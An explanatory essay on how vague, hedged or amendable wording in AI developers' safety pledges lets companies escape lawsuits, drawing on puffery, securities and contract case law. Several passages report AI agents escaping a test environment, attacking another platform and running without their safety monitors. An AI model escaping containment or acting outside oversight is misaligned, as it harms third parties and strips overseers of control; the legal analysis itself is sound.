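# Vague wording, hedges and amendment clauses in AI safety pledges, and how they defeat enforcement

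## What AI safety pledges are and which legal claims can enforce them

An AI safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer about what it will do to limit the risks of its models. Developers make these pledges in policy documents, blog posts, joint declarations with governments and, occasionally, signed agreements. The most serious risks they address are catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Whether anyone can enforce a pledge in court depends partly on where the company made it, but mostly on how the company worded it.

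OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains a typical pledge: "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks stemming from our models." OpenAI adds that if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, it will not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". Suppose OpenAI then released a model whose safeguards most outside experts thought plainly inadequate. The paragraphs below explain who could sue the company for breaking this pledge and what they would have to prove, mainly under the law of the United States and California.

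### Where companies make their pledges

The most detailed pledges are in frontier frameworks, which are developers' published policies for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Typically the developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, describes how it tests for them, and sets out the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

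These documents were voluntary until California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main duties have applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework and comply with it. These developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

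OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded by keeping a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 and comparable European rules. It also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its separate *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework".

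Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls the Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points out that OpenAI faces penalties only for failing to comply with the weaker document. For example, the campaign reads the Preparedness Framework as committing OpenAI to work with third parties on evaluations, whereas in the Frontier Governance Framework, its SB 53 framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. OpenAI openly presents the newer document as a legal baseline, but a journalist or campaigner who quotes the stronger pledge may well be quoting the one that carries no statutory penalty.

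Blog posts and advertisements are shorter and usually worded more confidently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026, describes how the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research and monitors them closely once its staff begin to use them. Such posts are addressed to the general public, so consumer protection law is a natural basis for claims about them. However, their wording can be open-ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published three months earlier, says the company "is strengthening" monitoring, alignment and security, which it could go on doing indefinitely.

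Companies also make joint declarations, usually at a ceremony and often with a government's endorsement. On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, affirmed eight principles at the White House. Four days later, the legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) separated the enforceable promises from the unenforceable ones. It judged that promises to test models internally and externally for a list of named risks, and to report capabilities and limitations publicly, were firm enough to enforce immediately. Others used words like "developing" and "prioritizing", which gave the companies leeway.

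A signed contract is the rarest form of pledge and the strongest legally. In October 2025, OpenAI wanted to reorganise its for-profit business, and California's attorney general had the power to object. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI made a series of representations and the attorney general agreed not to object. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

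Even so, the promises in the signed agreement vary widely in how specific they are. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the business, and compliance with that is easy to check. OpenAI also agreed that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Almost any measure, however small, would arguably satisfy this promise, so it would be hard to enforce even though the agreement is signed.

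### Four routes to court

Lawyers call a statement *actionable* if it can support a legal claim, provided that the claimant also proves the other elements of that claim. A company that made a clear promise can still win the case if it kept the promise or if the claimant was not entitled to enforce it.

Two of those other elements, materiality and reliance, recur. A statement is *material* if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision, such as whether to subscribe to a service or buy a share. A false claim about a model's safeguards could well be material to a hospital choosing a supplier, but a wrong date in the same document probably would not be. *Reliance* means that the claimant acted because of the statement. A customer who never read or heard of a safety pledge will struggle to show that it persuaded them to pay. The attorney general's lawyers evidently had reliance in mind when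 drafting the memorandum with OpenAI, because a clause headed "Reliance" records that the attorney general is relying on OpenAI's representations.

The table lists the four main routes. A *deception claim* here means a claim under consumer protection law that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them.

| Route | Who may sue | What the claimant must prove | What the wording must supply |
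|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The parties, and sometimes an outsider whom they meant the contract to benefit | An agreement in which each side gave something; the claimant's own performance, or an excuse for its absence; a breach; resulting harm | A definite promise that the company is not free to ignore |
| Deception claim | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state attorneys general; in California also some local prosecutors, and private persons who lost money or property | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point; private claimants generally also need reliance and loss | An express or implied claim that evidence could contradict |
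| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission; federal prosecutors; investors who bought or sold the company's securities | A material statement that was false or misleading when the company made it, usually with intent to deceive or recklessness; investors also need reliance and a loss that the deception caused | A specific statement, normally about present or past facts |
| SB 53 action | The California Attorney General only | That a large frontier developer broke its own SB 53 framework, or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance | Framework terms precise enough to tell compliance from breach, or a statement that evidence could show to be misleading |

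A contract claim is the least promising way to enforce OpenAI's pledge of "appropriate" mitigations, because OpenAI published the pledge on its own initiative and readers gave nothing in return. A business customer, unlike an ordinary reader, could change this by having the pledge written into its agreement with OpenAI.

SB 53 fits better because the pledge is in the document that OpenAI must comply with. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and, according to the text in AGORA, does not have to show that anyone relied on the framework or was harmed. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk outside its framework, such as in a blog post, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

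Deception claims cover the widest range of pledges. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* explains that the FTC can act on promises made in privacy policies, blog posts and public forums, including promises to follow voluntary principles. The agency has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It considers the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting gives companies less protection. The commentary acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom ruled on the agency's reading of such promises.

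Securities fraud is a narrower claim because it requires a statement that was false or misleading on the day the company made it. A company that sincerely makes a promise and breaks it a year later has not, for that reason alone, defrauded its investors. Securities fraud claims will matter more if OpenAI sells shares to the public, because there would be more shareholders who could sue. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI is reportedly planning to do this in 2027 or sooner.

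The table omits members of the public who fear a catastrophe but have bought neither the company's product nor its shares. They generally have no claim of their own by any of these routes, and can only try to persuade a public authority to bring one.

### How a case can end on the wording alone

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claim. The company can respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case, using a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in California's state courts. To decide, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they add up to a valid claim. If they do not, the judge dismisses the case "on the pleadings", meaning based only on the parties' written claims, before hearing any evidence of what the company did.

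A complaint might allege that OpenAI released a model after its own staff warned that the safeguards did not work. The judge would take this allegation as true. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the company promised "appropriate" mitigations and "acceptable" risk, that the framework attaches no number to either word, and that OpenAI judged that it had met both standards. If the judge agreed that these words state nothing a court could find false or broken, the warning would be irrelevant. The plaintiff would never reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and the public might never learn what the staff wrote.

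If OpenAI had instead promised not to release any model in its highest cyber risk tier until a named outside tester had published its results, the complaint would need to allege a release date, the model's tier and the absence of a published report. The company could still dispute those facts, but it would need evidence. Judges often let a plaintiff rewrite a failed complaint, and the plaintiff can then add facts about the company's conduct but cannot change the wording of the pledge.

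This obstacle is greatest for investors. Since 1995, federal law has required them to identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading, and it generally suspends discovery while the judge considers a motion to dismiss. Judges are more hesitant to dismiss consumer cases, because whether a statement would mislead a reasonable person is usually a question for evidence. But they do dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements so vague or boastful that the law assumes no reasonable person would rely on them. Public authorities have a further advantage because they can demand documents before they sue.

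California's current case against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, concerns what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) summarised as deceptive safety claims. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which the state can use against deceptive claims, and its public nuisance statute, which concerns harmful conduct and does not require a pledge.

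The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before filing suit. He alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted documents, but that it also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An ordinary customer would have had little chance of getting that admission before suing.

The complaint also includes an assurance that is easier to test. According to the attorney general, OpenAI told the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that the monitors which read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A court can compare that admission with the assurance of monitoring without first deciding what "appropriate" means. OpenAI can still argue that its assurances were too general to promise monitoring of every test, and the vagueness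 of "robust" helps that argument.

Companies have three main ways of wording a pledge so that a legal claim fails early. The simplest is vagueness, because a word such as "appropriate" sets no standard that a company could fail to meet. The second is hedging, which leaves the subject clear but turns the promise or fact into an opinion, a forecast, a conditional statement or a matter for the company's own judgement. A plaintiff then has to challenge the company's state of mind or its reading of the conditions. The third is a power to amend the pledge, which can defeat even a precise promise. A company that may rewrite its pledge alone can remove a commitment before it becomes inconvenient, and a court may doubt whether the company was ever bound. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "living document" and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

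## Puffery: statements too vague to be false

A company that uses the puffery defence argues that no reasonable person would have relied on its statement, so it does not have to show that the statement was true. AI developers may find it embarrassing to argue this about their own safety pledges, but the defence often works.

### Where the rule comes from

The puffery defence failed in its most famous case, *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English appeal decided in December 1892. The company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler three times a day for two weeks. A customer named Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and sued for the money. The company called its advertisement a "mere puff", but the judges, Lindley, Bowen and Smith, held the company to its promise. The advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 with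 a bank to show its sincerity, and Lindley could see no reason for saying this except to convince readers that the offer was serious.

The company also argued that the offer was too vague because it set no time limit on the protection. Lindley answered that a court could work out a reasonable period by asking a chemist what the ball contained and a doctor how long the ingredients would act. Bowen thought an ordinary reader would expect protection for as long as they kept using the ball. Carlill won on either view, since she was still using it when she fell ill. A promise can therefore omit a detail and still be enforceable if experts or ordinary readers can supply it.

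Judge Learned Hand gave the classic American explanation of the rule in *Vulcan Metals Co. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918). A company had bought a vacuum cleaner business and complained that the seller had exaggerated what the machines could do. Hand wrote that there are "some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously", and compared sellers' praise to the claims of campaign managers before an election. The buyer had been free to test the cleaner, so it could not complain about general praise, even if the seller knew the praise was false. However, the seller had also said that the cleaners had never been on sale, when its agents had sold a small number, perhaps 60, in western states. Hand ruled that a jury should decide whether this specific claim was fraudulent.

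Hand treated the buyer and seller as equals because the buyer could examine the product, and he said the result might be different for an ordinary customer. A layman gives more weight to a chemist's opinion of a compound than another chemist would. The public is in the layman's position with AI safety because it cannot inspect an unreleased model or read a developer's internal test results.

Later judges largely overlooked this limit, according to the advertising scholar Ivan Preston. *On Puffery*, by Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2019), summarises his history of the rule. Preston argues that nineteenth-century courts refused to help buyers who could easily have checked a claim themselves. Over time, this became an assumption that consumers ignore such claims altogether, which courts now apply to mass advertising that hardly anyone can check.

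### The modern test

Modern courts ask whether a statement is specific and measurable enough to prove false, and whether a reasonable person would rely on it. The two answers usually match, because judges assume that people rely on specific claims and discount general ones.

Many of the leading decisions come from disputes between competitors under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.*, a jury found the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." misleading, and the trial judge banned it and awarded Pizza Hut about $468,000. Judge E. Grady Jolly (2000), writing for a federal appeals court, held that the slogan was puffery when it stood alone, because nobody can measure whether one ingredient is "better" than another.

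Papa John's had also put the slogan at the end of advertisements contrasting its fresh-packed tomatoes and filtered water with its rivals' tomato paste and tap water. Jolly decided that "better" became a factual claim there, because Papa John's had given readers specific reasons to believe it. The claim was also misleading, since the evidence showed no measurable difference in the finished sauce or dough. Pizza Hut still lost the case because it had no evidence that the claim had influenced anyone's choice.

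The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made this distinction even more clearly in *Newcal Industries v. Ikon Office Solution* (2008). A competitor accused Ikon, which leased photocopiers, of making false promises to customers. The court dismissed the complaint about "flexibility" and lower copying costs as "classic puffery". It allowed the complaint about "95% up-time service" to continue, because a customer can check that figure by recording how often a copier works.

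A more recent decision concerns software security, which is probably the closest subject to AI safety. Rimini sells support for Oracle's software and told customers that they would be more secure with its service than with Oracle's. In *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this was puffery because Oracle had offered no objective way to measure security. Oracle's own expert had acknowledged that specialists "can reasonably disagree on what constitutes adequate security". An AI developer could similarly argue that specialists can reasonably disagree on which safeguards are "appropriate", and it could probably find experts to support that argument.

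But Rimini had also advertised "holistic security", which sounds just as vague, and the court held that this was false advertising. The trial judge had found that people in the industry use the phrase to mean protection at every layer of a system, including the source code. Rimini, which did not protect the source code, did not challenge that definition on appeal. Terms such as "sandbox" or "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) might likewise support a claim if experts could show that the field agrees on what the terms require.

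In *Taylor v. Burr Printing Co.* (1928), the Second Circuit observed that words like "quality" and "fitness" usually refer to the speaker's "individual yardstick", but that a speaker can make clear that they mean "some commonly accepted measure". In most safety pledges that use the word "appropriate", it refers to the speaker's own yardstick.

### Codes of conduct and safety records

Investors often sue after a scandal, citing a document in which the company described its high standards. Judge Dana Christensen (2017) dealt with such a suit in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard*. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned after the company found that he had falsified expense reports to hide a relationship with a contractor. The company's share price fell, and investors alleged a loss of $10 billion. They quoted its code of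 conduct, which included the line "We maintain accurate business records."

This looks like a factual claim, and Hurd's expense reports contradicted it. Christensen nevertheless dismissed the case, calling codes of conduct "inherently aspirational". In the judge's view, a code expresses a company's opinion about how staff should behave, and readers do not take it as a report that they always do. The judge also feared that a different ruling would let investors turn any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

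AI developers often write frontier frameworks in the same present tense ("we test", "we implement"), so they will probably make this argument. It is less convincing when a company's framework describes procedures it applies to its own models, since a reader would naturally take this as an account of what the company does.

Christensen's second reason for dismissing the case was that federal rules required Hewlett-Packard to publish ethics standards, so publishing them could hardly have affected an investor's decision. An AI developer that published its framework because of SB 53 could make the same argument against investors. The investors could reply that developers choose most of the thresholds and safeguards themselves, so a framework's content is informative even though publication is compulsory.

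Judge José Cabranes (2019) reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". Regulators then sent it more than 75 violation notices in under two years and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cabranes called the statements in Cigna's code of ethics "a textbook example of 'puffery'". He found the line about policies and procedures too generic to rely on, and noted that Cigna had surrounded it with warnings that the rules were complicated.

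Cabranes contrasted this with an earlier case in which investors in Jinkosolar, a solar manufacturer, had been allowed to sue. Jinkosolar had told them that it had installed pollution-control equipment and kept environmental teams "on duty 24 hours" at its factories in China. An investor could reasonably conclude from such details that the company was actually controlling its pollution.

Later judges have not read Singh as protecting every code of conduct from lawsuits. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York denies motion for judgment on the pleadings*, a New York federal court decided that Cabranes had set no such rule and let a claim based on a code go ahead. The lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that courts have even allowed some claims about boilerplate aspirations, and that the jewellery company Signet settled an investor lawsuit for $240 million.

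Investors have done better when a company described its safety record or a particular safety programme. *In re Massey Energy* (2012) followed an explosion that killed 29 workers at a West Virginia coal mine. Massey had repeatedly told investors about its low accident rate, and the judge let their claims proceed. Investors can compare an accident rate with injury records, so it is much easier to prove false than a general commitment to safety.

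*In re BP*, also in 2012, followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP had told investors about a new system for managing safety across its operations. The judge dismissed claims over many of the statements the investors challenged, but allowed one about how widely the system applied, because BP allegedly did not use it on rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon. For this claim, the investors only had to show that the system did not cover what BP had implied it covered, not that BP's approach to safety was bad.

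### Recent rulings on product safety and AI

In spring 2026, two New York federal judges ruled within three weeks of each other on safety claims by two manufacturers of recalled child car seats. One manufacturer, Nuna, had advertised that its products were "extensively tested", including at "accredited, independent labs", and exceeded American safety standards. The judge let the case continue because a reasonable buyer could take these claims as verifiable facts, even though Nuna had not named a particular standard (Tushnet 2026, *safety claims aren't vague in context of child car seats*).

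The other manufacturer, Columbus Trading Partners, had advertised a "higher standard of safety". Tushnet (2026), in *"higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats*, describes how a different judge dismissed the challenge to that phrase because standards are "necessarily aspirational", unlike a claim about the product itself. Tushnet mocks the court for expecting consumers to read like lawyers. The judge acknowledged that courts have also disagreed about Uber's claim to have "the strictest safety standards possible". An AI developer sued for boasting of high safety standards therefore has a good chance of getting the case dismissed, but one that says an independent laboratory tested its model should expect to have to prove it.

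In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, investors challenged Tesla's statements about its self-driving technology. According to *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026), the judge held that "superhuman" and a desire to get "as close to perfection as possible" were vague corporate optimism. But statements that the technology's safety "bears out in the statistics", and references to "objective numbers" on the low likelihood of injury, were actionable. Tesla still won dismissal. Electrek reports that its lawyers had also argued that describing safety as "paramount" and the cars as "absurdly safe" was puffery.

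In the Northern District of California's *Mendoza v. Tesla Inc.* (2025), a lawsuit by the family of a driver who died in a 2023 crash, the judge also singled out a 2020 statement that Tesla's statistics showed driving with Autopilot was safer than driving without it. The judge added that whether a statement misled anyone would depend on when Tesla made it, because the technology was changing rapidly. The same difficulty will arise with AI models, because a developer may replace a model within months of describing it.

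Lawsuits over exaggerated AI capabilities, which lawyers call "AI washing", have produced similar results. Jacobsen and Liu describe a January 2025 ruling on GigaCloud, an online marketplace, in which the judge dismissed complaints about "vague corporate-speak" but kept investors' claim that the company had lied about using AI in its logistics. Drawing on information from nine former employees who had worked on the logistics systems, the investors alleged that staff did many of the calculations manually.

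However, a lawsuit over a statement that includes a number can still fail. Investors in the software company GitLab challenged its claim that "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers", which anyone could check by counting. The judge dismissed the case in August 2025. According to Polek's *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (2026), the judge considered GitLab's statements forecasts or puffery, and also found that the investors had failed to show they were false. The investors had not identified any feature that fell short of what GitLab had claimed, according to National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025).

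### How context can make a vague phrase specific

A vague phrase can gain a definite meaning from its context, as Papa John's slogan did when the company paired it with comparisons of ingredients. Repeating the slogan alone did not give it that meaning. Of the 278 advertisements in the case, at most 31 contained the misleading comparisons, and Jolly found no evidence that people who saw the slogan elsewhere connected it with tomatoes or filtered water. A campaigner relying on a repeated safety slogan should therefore collect examples of the company explaining what the slogan meant.

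Reassurances after an accident carry more weight. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its code of conduct after a 2006 scandal in which its detectives spied on directors and journalists. Christensen wrote that the case "may have been closer" if Hurd's misconduct had resembled that scandal, because investors could then have read the code as a promise not to repeat it. BP's investors were in a stronger position because BP had been promising better safety management since a fatal explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005.

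In November 2026, four months after its agents escaped from a test environment, OpenAI published a post describing how it contains its models. If more agents escaped in the same way, a plaintiff could argue that readers had understood the post as a promise to prevent such escapes.

Companies also have less protection if they know facts that contradict their statements. In *In re Omnicare* (2014), which Christensen discussed, a pharmacy company told investors it was in material compliance with the law after its own audits had reportedly found pervasive Medicare fraud. The appeals court did not dismiss this boilerplate statement as too vague or immaterial. The investors lost because they had not adequately alleged intent to deceive. By the same logic, a developer should be careful about calling its safeguards effective after its own testers have reported that those safeguards failed.

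Courts disagree about how to use context. Jolly used it to decide whether a slogan was factual at all, whereas Christensen thought it was mainly relevant to whether a statement mattered to investors. Investors suing in California are therefore better off relying on a statement that is specific on its face.

### Do people really ignore puffery?

The main objection to the rule is that judges have no evidence for its central assumption, that nobody relies on vague praise. In *On Puffery*, Tushnet argues that the rule is really about "things courts ignore and won't rule on", because judges neither require nor allow evidence of how consumers react to the claims. If nobody relied on such praise, companies would presumably not spend so much on it. Tushnet gives the example of C&H Sugar, which the FTC had barred from claiming superiority without evidence. In 1995, the company persuaded the agency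 to let it say "C&H tastes best", because its competitors were benefiting from similar boasts.

Surveys suggest that people may also read precise meanings into vague words. When the FTC asked consumers about general environmental claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly", 61% took them to mean that a product was made from recycled materials, and 27% that it had no negative environmental impact. In response, the agency told companies not to make such claims without qualification, since they could hardly justify every reasonable interpretation. Tushnet notes that almost any court would act if a claim deceived 25% of consumers.

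The evidence about investors is weaker. Polek cites a 2025 study that found share prices rose more than usual after companies first made substantive disclosures about AI. This suggests that investors care about AI announcements, but it doesn't show that they rely on empty ones.

The courts' reply rests partly on how people *should* behave. Hand thought a buyer who takes sales talk seriously has only their own credulity to blame. Judges also worry about the consequences of a stricter rule. Jolly quoted a warning from an earlier decision that if every advertising claim counted as fact, the industry "would have to be liquidated in short order".

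Others object on free speech grounds. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) opposed an FTC proposal to treat biased AI answers as deceptive in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank's submission. They argued that the agency could not enforce companies' general claims of accuracy without judging the content of the answers. They accepted that it might still have a case against an AI company that made easily disproved health claims.

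Tushnet proposes that courts admit they dismiss some claims because they cannot determine whether the claims are true. This would probably not have helped Oracle, because nobody had a measure of security to apply. It would help a plaintiff who could show that many readers understood a phrase in the same specific and false sense. A survey might find, for example, that most people take "rigorously tested" to mean that someone outside the company did the testing. A private plaintiff may never get the chance to present such a survey, so the argument is more useful to the FTC, which does its own research.

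### Sorting five statements about AI safety

These five statements are all from OpenAI, and the later ones are easier to test. In 2025, the company wrote that it was "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". Szóka and colleagues call this "an aspirational promise", and a court would almost certainly agree. Nobody can measure "hard", and a company could work hard while its models became less reliable.

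The August 2026 claim that OpenAI "is strengthening" its monitoring, alignment and security is probably puffery too, but a little riskier for the company. It implies improvement, so a plaintiff could contradict it with evidence that OpenAI was cutting back its monitoring at the time. Without such evidence, the plaintiff would have no baseline or scale for showing that security had not improved.

OpenAI's pledge of "appropriate safety mitigations" against systemic risks combines a factual claim with a vague one. If OpenAI had no safeguards against one of those risks, a court could find the sentence false. A complaint that the safeguards were inadequate is more likely, but it would probably fail for the same reason as Oracle's complaint about security. Such a complaint could succeed if OpenAI defined "appropriate", for instance as stopping a stated percentage of attacks in a named test.

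In court, California is challenging OpenAI's alleged assurances of robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The adjectives are vague, but monitoring and sandboxes are specific measures, like the round-the-clock teams at Jinkosolar's factories. A claim that OpenAI did not have one of these measures in place should survive a puffery defence, but a claim that its monitoring was mediocre probably would not. The attorney general's case would be stronger if OpenAI already knew, when it gave these assurances, that agents had escaped its control.

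OpenAI's later acknowledgement that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" is factual because it identifies the system and the occasion, and computer logs could disprove it. This is an admission, not a pledge, but OpenAI could make a pledge just as definite. If it promised to run its monitors on every evaluation, a single unmonitored evaluation would prove a breach.

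## Opinions, forecasts and conditions: how hedged wording limits liability

A company can weaken even a definite promise, such as one to run monitors on every evaluation, by hedging it. If it writes "we believe our monitors cover every evaluation", a claimant who finds an unmonitored evaluation has shown only that the company was mistaken, which is usually not enough to make it liable.

Courts have worked out the rules on beliefs and forecasts mostly in securities cases, and the rules on conditions and discretion mostly in contract cases.

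### "We believe the risks are acceptable"

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court decided when an opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, the pharmacy company from the 2014 Medicare case, had said it believed its contracts complied with the law. It said this in a registration statement, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued, and instead of alleging that Omnicare had lied, they argued that it was liable because its opinion was wrong.

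Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, disagreed. Readers understand that "we believe we are obeying the law" is less certain than "we are obeying the law", so a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong. But Kagan described three ways an opinion can still create liability.

The most obvious way a stated opinion can create liability is if the company does not hold it. If a developer's leaders have privately concluded that a model is too dangerous, the statement "we believe the risks are acceptable" misstates what they think. To prove this, a claimant generally needs internal messages or a whistleblower.

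A statement of opinion can also contain a false factual claim. Kagan imagined a company that says it believes its televisions have the highest resolution because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If the competitors have the same technology, the statement is partly false even if the belief is sincere. Similarly, "we believe the risks are acceptable because outside experts tested the model" would be false if no outside expert had tested it.

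Finally, an opinion can mislead readers about its basis. Investors expect a company to make some legal inquiry before giving a formal opinion that it complies with the law, so the opinion could mislead them if the company had never consulted a lawyer, or knew that the federal government took the opposite view. The company does not have to report every doubt, and Kagan thought it could stay silent about one junior lawyer who disagreed with six senior colleagues. A developer could probably leave out one engineer's objection, but not its whole testing team's advice against release. An investor who sues must identify the particular facts that the company left out, which Kagan called "no small task".

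The Ninth Circuit has applied these rules to securities fraud claims since 2017, so they also cover statements made outside registration statements. But readers may expect less research behind an opinion in a blog post, which makes it harder to show that the company misled them about the opinion's basis.

"We believe" is often the honest way to write about AI safety, since nobody can yet prove that a model's safeguards will hold. Kagan noted that companies can protect themselves by explaining the basis of an opinion or admitting how tentative it is. For example, "We believe the risks are acceptable, based on four weeks of internal testing and no outside review" would protect the developer better than the opinion alone and be much more useful to readers.

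### "We expect" and "we aim"

Federal law is more lenient about forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a *safe harbour*, or protection from liability, for forward-looking statements. These include management's plans and objectives as well as financial projections, so the safe harbour could cover most safety pledges about the future.

A company qualifies for protection if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings about what might prevent it from coming true. It also qualifies if the investor fails to prove that the people responsible actually knew the statement was false. Because either condition is enough, the Ninth Circuit has held that a forecast with a proper label and warnings is protected whatever the speaker knew.

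Warnings are meaningful if they address the particular forecast. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), American Express had said it expected losses on its risky bonds to fall, then took a charge of more than $800 million. The Second Circuit considered its warnings too vague, partly because the company had not updated them as its problems grew. American Express still won, because the investors could not show that it knew the forecast was false. A developer that warned only that "AI development involves risks" would probably lose the protection given to meaningful warnings too, but it could still win for the same reason American Express did.

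The law protects statements of aims particularly well. Tesla said in 2017 that it was "on track" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and missed the target. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that this was a protected statement about Tesla's goal. The investors who sued had to point to a false statement about a specific present or past fact, such as how many cars the factory was already making. An AI developer that says it is "on track" to secure its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) could use the same defence.

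A company cannot protect a statement of present fact by attaching it to a forecast. In *In re Quality Systems* (2017), a software company had combined growth forecasts with descriptions of its current sales, and the Ninth Circuit held that the safe harbour did not cover the descriptions. If a company says "We have doubled our security team and expect to prevent theft", an investor can therefore test the claim about the team immediately.

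Congress also made the safe harbour unavailable for statements in an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public, and for companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC. It applies only to private securities lawsuits, so a company cannot use it against the SEC or a state attorney general enforcing consumer law.

Companies going public can still use an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution". Its best-known case is *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), about bonds that financed the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The Third Circuit dismissed the bondholders' claims because the prospectus also gave specific reasons why it might not, including the casino's size and lack of operating history. The court said a general warning that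 investments are risky would not usually be enough.

### "Where appropriate"

A developer that promises outside testing "where appropriate" has made a conditional promise. If the promise is in a contract, a claimant must normally prove that testing was appropriate, so it matters who decides that. If the contract does not specify who decides, courts tend to ask what a reasonable person would have thought, and both sides can call experts. If the wording is "where we consider it appropriate", the company usually only has to show that it made the decision honestly.

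In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he found tenants whose leases were "satisfactory" to him. The California Supreme Court said that judges ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied if a condition concerns commercial quality or mechanical fitness, but only whether the party's dissatisfaction is honest if it concerns taste or judgement. The court treated the choice of tenants as a matter of judgement. In an AI safety pledge, whether a filter blocks a known attack is probably closer to mechanical fitness, but a company would argue that the acceptability of a catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement.

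A party to a contract also usually cannot avoid an obligation by preventing its condition from being met. If a developer promised a customer that it would withdraw a model whenever testing revealed a dangerous capability, it probably could not escape that promise by cancelling the tests.

Even a numerical condition can leave the decision to the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the baseline rate, and automated research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase.

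Anthropic reported in August 2026 that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November, Anthropic decided it had met the threshold. Anyone arguing that it should have done so in July would have to overturn the company's judgement on a question that informed outsiders could not settle.

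### "Sufficiently minimize risk"

OpenAI's rule forbids deploying a model with unacceptable risk unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI has not said how much reduction would be sufficient.

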